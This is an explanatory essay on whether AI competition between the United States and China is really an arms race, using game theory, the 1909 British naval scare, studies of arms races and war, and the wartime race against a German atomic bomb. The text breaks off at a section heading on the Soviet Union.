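# Describing AI as an Arms Race: Earlier Race Scares, the Harm They Did, and the Scholars Who Object

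## What an arms race is, and how talk of a race can start one

An arms race is a build-up of military power by two or more rivals, each reacting to the other, with no fixed end point. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, traces the idea's prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors built warships against one another. It returned in the 1930s with German rearmament, and again in the 1950s and 1960s with nuclear weapons. Governments, companies and journalists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to competition between the United States and China. Some build-ups that people have called races were races, but in others only one side was seriously competing, and officials made policy in the mistaken belief that both were.

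### The terms

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in *Arms Races* (1958) as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that comes from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Argentina and Chile, for instance, built up their navies against each other from 1890 until 1902, and stopped with what a note to the 1987 reprint of the essay calls the world's first naval arms control agreement.

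Huntington counted thirteen such races from 1840 onwards, and admitted that his choice of cases and dates might look arbitrary. In the reprint's count, five ended in war, after about five years on average. Three ended in arms control, four petered out after about twenty years, and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union was still running. Races can clearly end without war, though the sorting is rough. The Anglo-German naval race counts as having petered out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war.

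Race framing means describing a technology as a contest that one country must win, whether or not the description is accurate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Great-power competition is the broader view that rivalry between the strongest states is the main fact of world politics and should guide policy. The AI Now Institute quotes a 2021 example of this view from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

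Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, as American experts did in the late 1950s when they warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. Suboptimal arming is the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up poorly matched to the danger a state faces. The American rush to build missiles after that warning is a fair example because, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States did not need it to deter a Soviet first strike.

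A state can be right to take part in an arms race, though. Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that if a state's surroundings require a build-up, arming is its best policy, even after accounting for the risk that the build-up will provoke a war.

Securitization means treating an issue as a matter of national survival so that governments can set aside ordinary debate and rules. AI companies move toward this when they argue, as OpenAI has, that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in a race with China.

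### Four tests for a race

A build-up is an arms race only when at least two participants are pursuing the same goal, and each knows of the other's effort and is reacting to it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who combines the tests of participants and goal: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." In an arms race, winning means gaining a better balance of power against a particular rival. Two countries may both be building ships, but if one wants to command the oceans and the other wants to guard its harbours, they are not competing for the same thing.

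Huntington listed among the preconditions of an arms race each state's awareness that its own arms policy depends on the other's. The United States Navy grew through the 1880s and 1890s, but apparently without regard to what any other power was doing, so Huntington did not count its growth as an arms race. He pointed out that states arm for many reasons, including to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

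The knowledge test is harder to apply than it looks, because governments act on what they believe about a rival. With battleships they could count hulls. Lewis doubts that anyone has agreed measures for AI, and finds so many statistics on offer that an artful selection can tell any story. The Bulletin's article reports a further worry from the AI expert Missy Cummings: a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and others may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. (Whether AI passes the four tests depends on Chinese aims as much as on American ones.)

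A case can also fail the tests for an arms race one year and pass them the next. Suppose a government wrongly believes that a rival is racing, and starts to arm. The rival notices and arms in response. The two now have the same goal and are watching and reacting to each other, so the claim that they are in a race, which was false at first, has become true.

### The security dilemma

Countries with no hostile intentions toward each other can still end up in an arms race. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation, the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without making anyone else less safe. But Britain between the world wars needed a navy large enough to keep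 its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis replies that Japan had to live with the consequences of British policy, whatever Britain wanted.

The dilemma is more severe for a state that has more to lose if it trusts a rival and is betrayed. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island and politically stable, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure. Americans disagreed about the same kind of risk when they argued over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates said that if the Russians got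 the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

Statesmen who do not see the security dilemma make it worse. When the Senate examined the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues them. A state that reasons this way knows its own arms are defensive, assumes other states know it too, and takes any objection as proof of bad intent. But a frightened state would also object, and would be mistaken for an aggressive one.

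Jervis set out two models of what happens next. In the spiral model, arming provokes the rival. One side threatens or punishes, expecting the other to behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, and the first concludes that it was too mild. In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. One side makes concessions, expecting gratitude, but the other infers that pressure works, demands more, and dismisses later warnings. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, points out that both models trace war to a state misjudging how its rival will respond. The spiral model implies that the state should conciliate its rival, while the deterrence model implies that it should stand firm.

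Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, quote Hans Morgenthau's view that the First World War came exclusively from fear of a disturbance in the European balance of power. On that view, the war was the result of a spiral. The Second World War is the opposite case. Jervis says that the British, partly because they understood the first war in this way, took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and that the policy they chose, which would have suited such a man, "helped destroy Europe".

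So the choice between the models depends largely on whether the rival wants more than it now admits. The handout adds that the choice also depends on whether the rival knows this about itself. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, since it is only probing. Some aggressors sincerely think of themselves as victims, and conciliating them may be safer. It also matters whether a concession would give the rival the means to take still more.

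### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows how talk can start a race. Two countries must each decide whether to race for a weapon or hold back. The table gives the payoffs to one country, and the other country's payoffs are the same.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Racing alone brings some advantage, but it costs money and leaves a hostile neighbour, so it is worth 3. If both race, both spend the money and neither gains on the other, so each gets 2. The worst result is to hold back while the other side races.

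If one country thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above two-thirds.

Suppose both countries start at *p* = 0.8. Restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both restrain and each gets 4. Then a minister or a newspaper persuades the people of one country that the other may well be racing already, and *p* falls there to 0.5. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so that country races, although nobody's aims have changed and its rival has done nothing. The rival's best reply is to race too, which gets it 2 instead of 0. Each country now gets 2 instead of 4, and whoever gave the warning can cite the rival's new programme as proof.

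Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Jervis saw that a hunter, just by voicing doubts about the others, makes them more likely to fear that he will desert, and so more likely to desert themselves. That in turn gives him more reason to desert.

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström prove a version of this result. In their model, two leaders each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action without knowing how averse the other is to aggression. A third person, a hawk with influence in one of the countries, can only make a public statement. The statement affects the leaders' choices even though everyone knows what this person wants. The leader at home expects the foreign leader to hear it and turn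 hawkish, and so turns hawkish first, out of fear. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, even if the home leader is already a hawk.

The earlier paper by the same pair shows that talk can also reduce the danger of conflict. When few leaders would be aggressive no matter what, messages between the two rivals themselves can make peace almost certain. The paper also cites Thucydides' explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. Envoys from Corcyra wanted Athens on their side in a local quarrel with Corinth, and their deciding argument was that war with Sparta was coming anyway, so Athens should strike first.

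### Change one number

If the 3 is raised to a 5, racing alone becomes better than mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is still worth 4*p*, so racing is the better choice at every probability. At *p* = 0.8 racing is worth 4.4 and restraint 3.2, and at *p* = 0.5 racing is worth 3.5 and restraint 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The country will race whether it hears an alarmist speech or a reassuring one. Both countries still finish with 2 when they could have had 4, but here the cause is the payoffs rather than the rhetoric.

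That conclusion holds for a game played once. Jervis notes that if the same two countries meet repeatedly, each has a reason to protect future cooperation, and the situation becomes more like the stag hunt. Inspections help, and so does breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little damage. None of this helps much in a contest that one side could win permanently.

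Analysts can also produce the prisoner's dilemma by leaving out a case. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It covered the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built. The author conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but he recommended building because the worst case was Russia building alone. Jervis found the memorandum and noticed that it never considers the case in which neither country builds. Removing the 4 from the table above would likewise make racing look like the only sensible course.

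Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these two games the United States and China are playing. It is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching powerful AI before authoritarian ones do. Anyone who values arriving first highly enough would give it a 5 in the table. Others would give it a lower number, because they expect that whoever builds such a system may lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for this reason that the race is a "trust dilemma", its name for the stag hunt, in which a country should hold back as long as it expects the other to. In its worked example, the United States thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence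 if America does not, and considers losing control of the system exactly as bad as decisive Chinese military advantage. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or Chinese dominance much worse, can follow the same reasoning and conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the AI race is a stag hunt, the way officials talk is itself a danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes the narrative of an inevitable race, which it says has taken hold even though so far only Washington seems to be spreading it. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. A defender of racing could reasonably reply to both that knowing your own payoffs doesn't tell you the other side's. Baliga and Sjöström's work lends this reply some support. A leader who would gladly hold back may still race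 for fear that the rival is one of the few who never would, and slightly more peaceable leaders may then race for fear of that leader. In their model, this fear spreads until everyone races, unless some leaders are known to be peaceable enough to hold back whatever happens.

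## Britain's naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British government learned that Germany had ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, concluded that Germany might overtake Britain in modern battleships by 1912, which proved badly wrong. Battleships are hard to hide and easy to count, so the mistake was in the forecast.

### The Dreadnought and the German navy laws

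HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four and a mixture of smaller guns. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, faster than other battleships. Older battleships could neither match its long-range fire nor outrun it. Navies soon measured their strength in "dreadnoughts", a term that came to cover all ships of the new pattern, including the fast and more lightly armoured battle cruisers. Britain had many more of the older battleships than Germany did, but much of that lead was now worthless, and Britain started with a lead of one dreadnought.

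Britain followed a two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. Germany was openly building a large fleet. Its parliament, the Reichstag, had passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 and enlarged the programme in 1906 and 1908. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the minister responsible, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would avoid a confrontation with Germany. The German budget for 1908 paid for three battleships and a battle cruiser, while Britain ordered two dreadnoughts that year.

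The race was real, because each country knew what the other was building and took that into account in its own building, and their aims in the North Sea were incompatible. The published figures made it clear that Britain would lose its lead if it kept ordering two ships to Germany's four.

### The reports from Germany

*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by the historian Matthew Seligmann, uses the Admiralty's papers to give the fullest account of what it knew. From 1905 the naval attachés in Berlin toured German shipyards and sent home high estimates of what the yards could build. These caused little alarm at first, because a dreadnought's heavy guns and their mountings took the longest to make. But the attachés also saw that Krupp, which made most of Germany's naval guns, was enlarging its works at Essen. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, estimated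 that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six.

Rumours that Germany was starting ships early reached attachés in Berlin that same month. The departing British attaché, Commander Dumas, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in early August that the Germans were starting slightly ahead of schedule, "almost wholly for business purposes and so as not to discharge men". Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, passed on much the same explanation ten days later. This explanation was largely correct, and the Admiralty had it half a year before the panic.

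In October a Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships due for ordering after 1 April 1909 already had their builders. The new attaché, Captain Heath, confirmed the story and added that the yards were collecting materials. Two of the yards under suspicion would not let him in. The Admiralty therefore turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers, who travelled to Germany in late February. At Hamburg he found no ships beyond those already known, though he thought the yard was gathering material for another. The Danzig yard refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that workmen had begun the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British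 arms firms used in a year.

### Mulliner

Popular accounts give the leading role to another businessman, Herbert Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a campaigners' history, calls the affair a "cooked up conspiracy". Mulliner's firm had invested in a plant for heavy guns but had no orders for it. In May 1906 he wrote to the government to warn that Krupp was expanding, and he continued his warnings for three years. On 3 March 1909 he met ministers at 10 Downing Street, and about ten days later the government published its plans for a larger navy.

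Seligmann's work makes it hard to believe that Mulliner caused the scare, although the timing looks damning. The Admiralty knew in 1905 that Krupp was expanding. When Mulliner's first letter arrived, a senior officer noted that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". When Mulliner wrote again in 1908, Slade remarked that his information only confirmed what the attachés had reported.

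The Admiralty was less careful about Dawson. On 5 April 1909 the First Lord, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the Admiralty had so far bought its 12-inch gun mountings from only two firms, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. One of them was Vickers, Dawson's employer, which therefore stood to gain from a bigger naval programme at least as surely as Mulliner's firm did. That interest was a reason to seek confirmation of Dawson's report from Danzig, but the report was sound. The attaché, the Berlin newspaper and eventually Tirpitz all confirmed what he had said about the early orders.

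Mulliner's plant was still short of work that summer. Hansard for 14 July 1909 records an MP asking McKenna to order gun mountings from Coventry "in the interests of the Empire", since valuable machinery was standing idle. McKenna had placed a trial order for guns and promised nothing more. Mulliner left the firm, and in August he began writing to *The Times* about his warnings and his visit to Downing Street, which led to his being cast as the villain of the scare. *Arming All Sides* adds that Coventry received large orders soon after a rear admiral replaced him.

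### "We want eight"

The general expectation had been that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty calculated that Germany would have 17 if ships that started early also finished early, and might have 21 if it did the same the next year. Britain expected to have 18.

McKenna asked the cabinet for six new ships, and then for eight. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill led the opposition to him. Lloyd George called the evidence "contractors' gossip". *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes the dispute as dividing both the parties and the cabinet. It soon became public. George Wyndham, a Conservative MP, coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and music halls took it up. In the *Daily Mail*, Robert Blatchford warned that Germany was preparing to invade. The Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour,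 gave the Commons a figure of 25 German ships, which was higher than the Admiralty's.

| German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Ships |
|---|---|
| Earlier British assumption | 13 |
| Admiralty, if the 1909 ships finished early | 17 |
| Admiralty, if Germany repeated this the next year | 21 |
| Balfour | 25 |
| Completed | 10 |

The government first announced four ships, with four more to follow if the fears proved justified. In March the navy's budget for the year rose by £2,823,200. On 26 July the Commons approved the second four ships by 290 votes to 98. The eight ships cost far more than the March increase, which covered only one year. To pay for them and for the Liberals' social programme, Lloyd George introduced the "people's budget", which raised taxes and set off a constitutional crisis.

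At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that his ministry had promised two contracts early to get a better price. He said that the builders would receive no money until the Reichstag approved it, and that he expected delivery 36 months after the official date. Neither ship entered service early, and Germany did not have 21 dreadnoughts until after the First World War had begun.

### An honest mistake

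Seligmann argues convincingly that the Admiralty believed its own case, though some historians have suspected it of using the German threat to get money. McKenna had come to office as an opponent of naval spending, yet he staked his career on the eight ships. The Fourth Sea Lord, an officer on the navy's governing board, gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. A confidential naval intelligence publication still recorded the early contracts as fact in 1913, when there was no longer a budget to win.

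The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, however early they started. Nearly all the armour plate came from one combine, which the German navy could not hurry, and officials kept changing designs during construction. British visitors had reported at length on the excellent workshops, but the intelligence papers show little sign that the British knew about these delays.

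Seligmann thinks the most likely explanation, and the most charitable, is prudence. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early and had now done it, so the British stopped taking his word. Fisher wanted "a large margin against lying". A Foreign Office clerk wrote that the important thing was not what the Germans said they intended but "what they can do when the need arises". Prudence is a fair defence of building some extra ships, since Britain was an island that imported much of its food and could not risk losing control of the sea. It is a weaker defence of McKenna, who inflated the threat, though without lying, when he told the prime minister as a fact that German building capacity was "at this moment equal to ours".

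The mistake also damaged German trust in Britain. In 1912 Churchill, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, proposed that both countries stop building warships for a year. *Arming All Sides* quotes Tirpitz dismissing the offer as "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". Each navy now saw the other's reassurances as tricks, which makes a security dilemma worse.

### Do arms races lead to war?

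Political scientists have tried to answer this by studying disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. They compare how often the disputes that followed an arms race ended in war with how often the others did.

In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. To decide what counted as a race, he multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military strength. That product can be high even when only one side is arming quickly. Growth of 30 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other gives the same product as 9 and 10 per cent. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war could count as many cases.

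In 1983, Paul Diehl recoded the disputes with a different index and without splitting up the wars in this way. He found that three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with nine of the 73 that didn't. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about three-quarters of the wars in his data had no arms race before them.

Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then ran the test with several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes. The link was positive and significant every time, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The last row below uses Diehl's own index, so his way of measuring races cannot be the whole reason he found no link.

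| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's data, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as disputes that did not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten thousand. But 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race did not end in war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

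All three studies begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that frightened both sides into leaving each other alone. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoids this problem by first listing the arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. The study found that the races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that they deterred anyone. This is the best evidence in the debate against the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace.

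The link between arms races and war still does not show that the arming caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that expect to fight will probably arm first, and would probably fight even if they didn't. Gibler and his colleagues tried to account for this hostility with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps, and they still found the link. But no model can fully measure how hostile two governments are, and Nioutsikos, reviewing the debate later, thought it had reached a stalemate. Part of the difficulty is that spending figures look the same whether or not two countries are arming against each other.

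### The naval race and 1914

Britain and Germany did go to war, though by Huntington's count their naval race had already ended in 1912. That February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to negotiate a limit on naval building. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain wanted a smaller German fleet, but neither got what it wanted. Germany never caught up, and by 1914 its navy was the second largest in the world, roughly 40 per cent smaller than Britain's.

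Historians generally treat the naval race as a reason that Britain and Germany were on opposite sides, but attribute the outbreak of war to other causes. The German fleet alarmed the British and pushed them closer to France. Fritz Fischer and John Röhl, who lay much of the blame for the war on Germany, stress the Kaiser's meeting with his military chiefs in December 1912. That meeting was mainly a response to Russian rearmament and Serbia's victories in the Balkans, along with messages from Britain, rather than to the number of dreadnoughts. The crisis of July 1914 also began in the Balkans, and Britain entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium.

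Lord Noel-Baker, a veteran campaigner for disarmament, was still making a much stronger claim in 1979. He told the House of Lords that the politicians of Mulliner's day had all agreed that Mulliner played a very serious part in causing the First World War. Noel-Baker was reasonably warning against exaggerated claims about Soviet weapons, but he credited Mulliner with far more influence than the Admiralty ever did.

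## The race against a German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain set out to build an atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. German scientists had an early start, but in 1942, just as the American effort was becoming industrial, the German government decided against a full bomb programme. The Allies were not certain of this until the last months of the war in Europe, and by then they had other reasons to continue.

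### Einstein's letter

In the winter of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that uranium atoms can split when neutrons strike them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. By the summer of 1939 he was a refugee in the United States, where he and two fellow Hungarians persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.

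In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) warned that a single bomb, brought in by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. The only facts he gave about Germany were that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official belonged to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. He asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and find money for experiments then funded from university budgets.

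Roosevelt also responded modestly. He appointed a committee of the director of the Bureau of Standards, an army officer and a naval officer, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's own history of the project. The committee first met on 21 October 1939, and little came of it for two years.

The British did more to start the project. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of the rare isotope uranium 235, rather than tons of uranium. A government committee called MAUD checked their argument and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the committee estimated a bomb would take two or three years, soon enough to matter in the war. Roosevelt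 heard the findings that October and approved a serious effort. The army's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, formally began in August 1942.

### What the Allies knew

The Allies had good reason to worry. Germans had discovered fission, and many Allied scientists thought Germany might be two years ahead. According to HistoryNet, after the Allies attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly repaired it.

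But the fear went well beyond the evidence. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence reports on German work and had assumed that the Germans were as clever as his own colleagues and had drawn the same conclusions. His alarm seems to have been genuine, though it was also an argument for spending more on his own programme.

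The Allies' view of the danger then changed slowly, and not everywhere at once.

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton | Germany could have bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German work is going nowhere |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, secretary of war | "we are probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson | America "had been in a serious race" |
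| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, physicist | Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
| Spring 1945 | General Leslie Groves | A German bomb in this war is definitely impossible |

Preston (2017) blames the long delay on fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case. In January 1944, for example, Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed with the British that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he would not consider the question settled while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. Spying was unlikely ever to satisfy him, because failing to find a bomb project would not prove that Germany had none.

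Some of the best evidence about Germany's progress was in its published physics journals. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read several years of these journals for the British and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, examined a newly printed German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he cautioned that their ignorance might be feigned. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on the journals alone, but they think the Americans probably never studied them systematically.

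### The German decision of 1942

The German army took over uranium research on the day Germany invaded Poland, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. A few dozen scientists experimented with model reactors and ways of separating isotopes. Germany was winning the war, and its leaders saw no need for a powerful new weapon.

After the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, Army Ordnance decided that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian council. According to the historian Mark Walker, the physicists then had to win over political and military leaders to keep their funding and stay away from the front. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, told officials that uranium 235 and plutonium would make explosives of unimaginable force, but did not promise a bomb in time to affect the war.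 In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked what resources he would need. Holloway says Heisenberg named a very small sum, which Speer took to mean the physicists were not serious. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead, and the uranium work continued on a small scale.

Historians still disagree about what the German physicists were trying to do. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that they knowingly worked on a weapons programme. Popp and colleagues reply that a German bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started". Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch and Peierls calculation, so no minister had a sound basis for a decision. Popp and colleagues put the whole German budget at about 10 million marks, or 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, about 500 times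 as much.

Both sides accept that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required. They differ more over the early years, which matter most for judging the Allies' fear of a German bomb. Walker considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Even Popp and colleagues think Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940.

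There was something like a race until 1942, though neither country was trying hard yet. After that, only one side was trying to build a bomb, and neither knew much about the other's work. Heisenberg had won continued support partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on uranium, just as Compton used the Germans to argue for more work in Chicago. German intelligence seems to have had no idea of the scale of the American factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the project was kept secret mainly to prevent Germany from finding out, and that he could find little published on whether the secrecy worked.

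### The Alsos mission

Ordinary intelligence officers could not judge German progress because the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept them from learning anything about atomic energy. In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, therefore suggested that the project do its own spying. This led to Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe.

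The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes the evidence the Allied team gathered. Two physicists in Italy guessed that Germany would need at least ten years to build a bomb. In Paris the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress, though many of the Allies did not entirely trust him. In November 1944 the team entered Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, found a large collection of their papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

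Groves waited for more evidence. In the spring of 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of what was available in Europe, and he told Marshall that the find seemed to remove any remaining possibility of a German atomic bomb.

By then Alsos also had the task of keeping German scientists and materials away from the Soviet Union. An important uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, lay in the area the Soviets were due to occupy. At Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed it on 15 March 1945. Holloway says Soviet intelligence understood what the Americans were doing.

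### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005), a blog post, quotes his reason for joining. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb, and that the Allies would never use theirs, "not even against the Germans".

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words. He was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. He still stayed for some months because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*. He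 resigned once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, the only scientist to leave on those grounds, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

When Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos, the security staff had a dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. It contained dates that he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. The official reason for his departure was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

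Rotblat says the most common reason others stayed was curiosity. Many physicists wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He adds that these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and left the decision to others. That is a harsh judgment from someone who had left, and it rests on his own conversations. But he did not claim to be better than his colleagues, and he could not promise that he would act differently in the same situation again.

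The timing also made the project hard to stop. The first reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, started up in September 1944, and two more followed in December and February. Most of the money had gone into Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the Allies were learning that Germany had no bomb just as these plants were beginning to produce results. Popp and colleagues say that by 1944 the project had so much momentum that continuing was beyond question.

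Japan had meanwhile become the target. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organizer, had told the president that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. Japan had no serious nuclear programme, so the bomb became a weapon to use rather than a deterrent. Many scientists never discussed this change.

*The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes the committee that scientists in Chicago formed under the physicist James Franck, with Szilárd and Eugene Rabinowitch as leading members. The Franck Report, which went to Stimson in June 1945, urged the government not to use nuclear weapons against civilian populations and called for international control of nuclear energy. In July, a petition by Szilárd warned that rival powers with uncontrolled bombs would put American cities in danger of sudden annihilation. Neither changed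 the government's plans, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

### The Soviet Union draws its own conclusions

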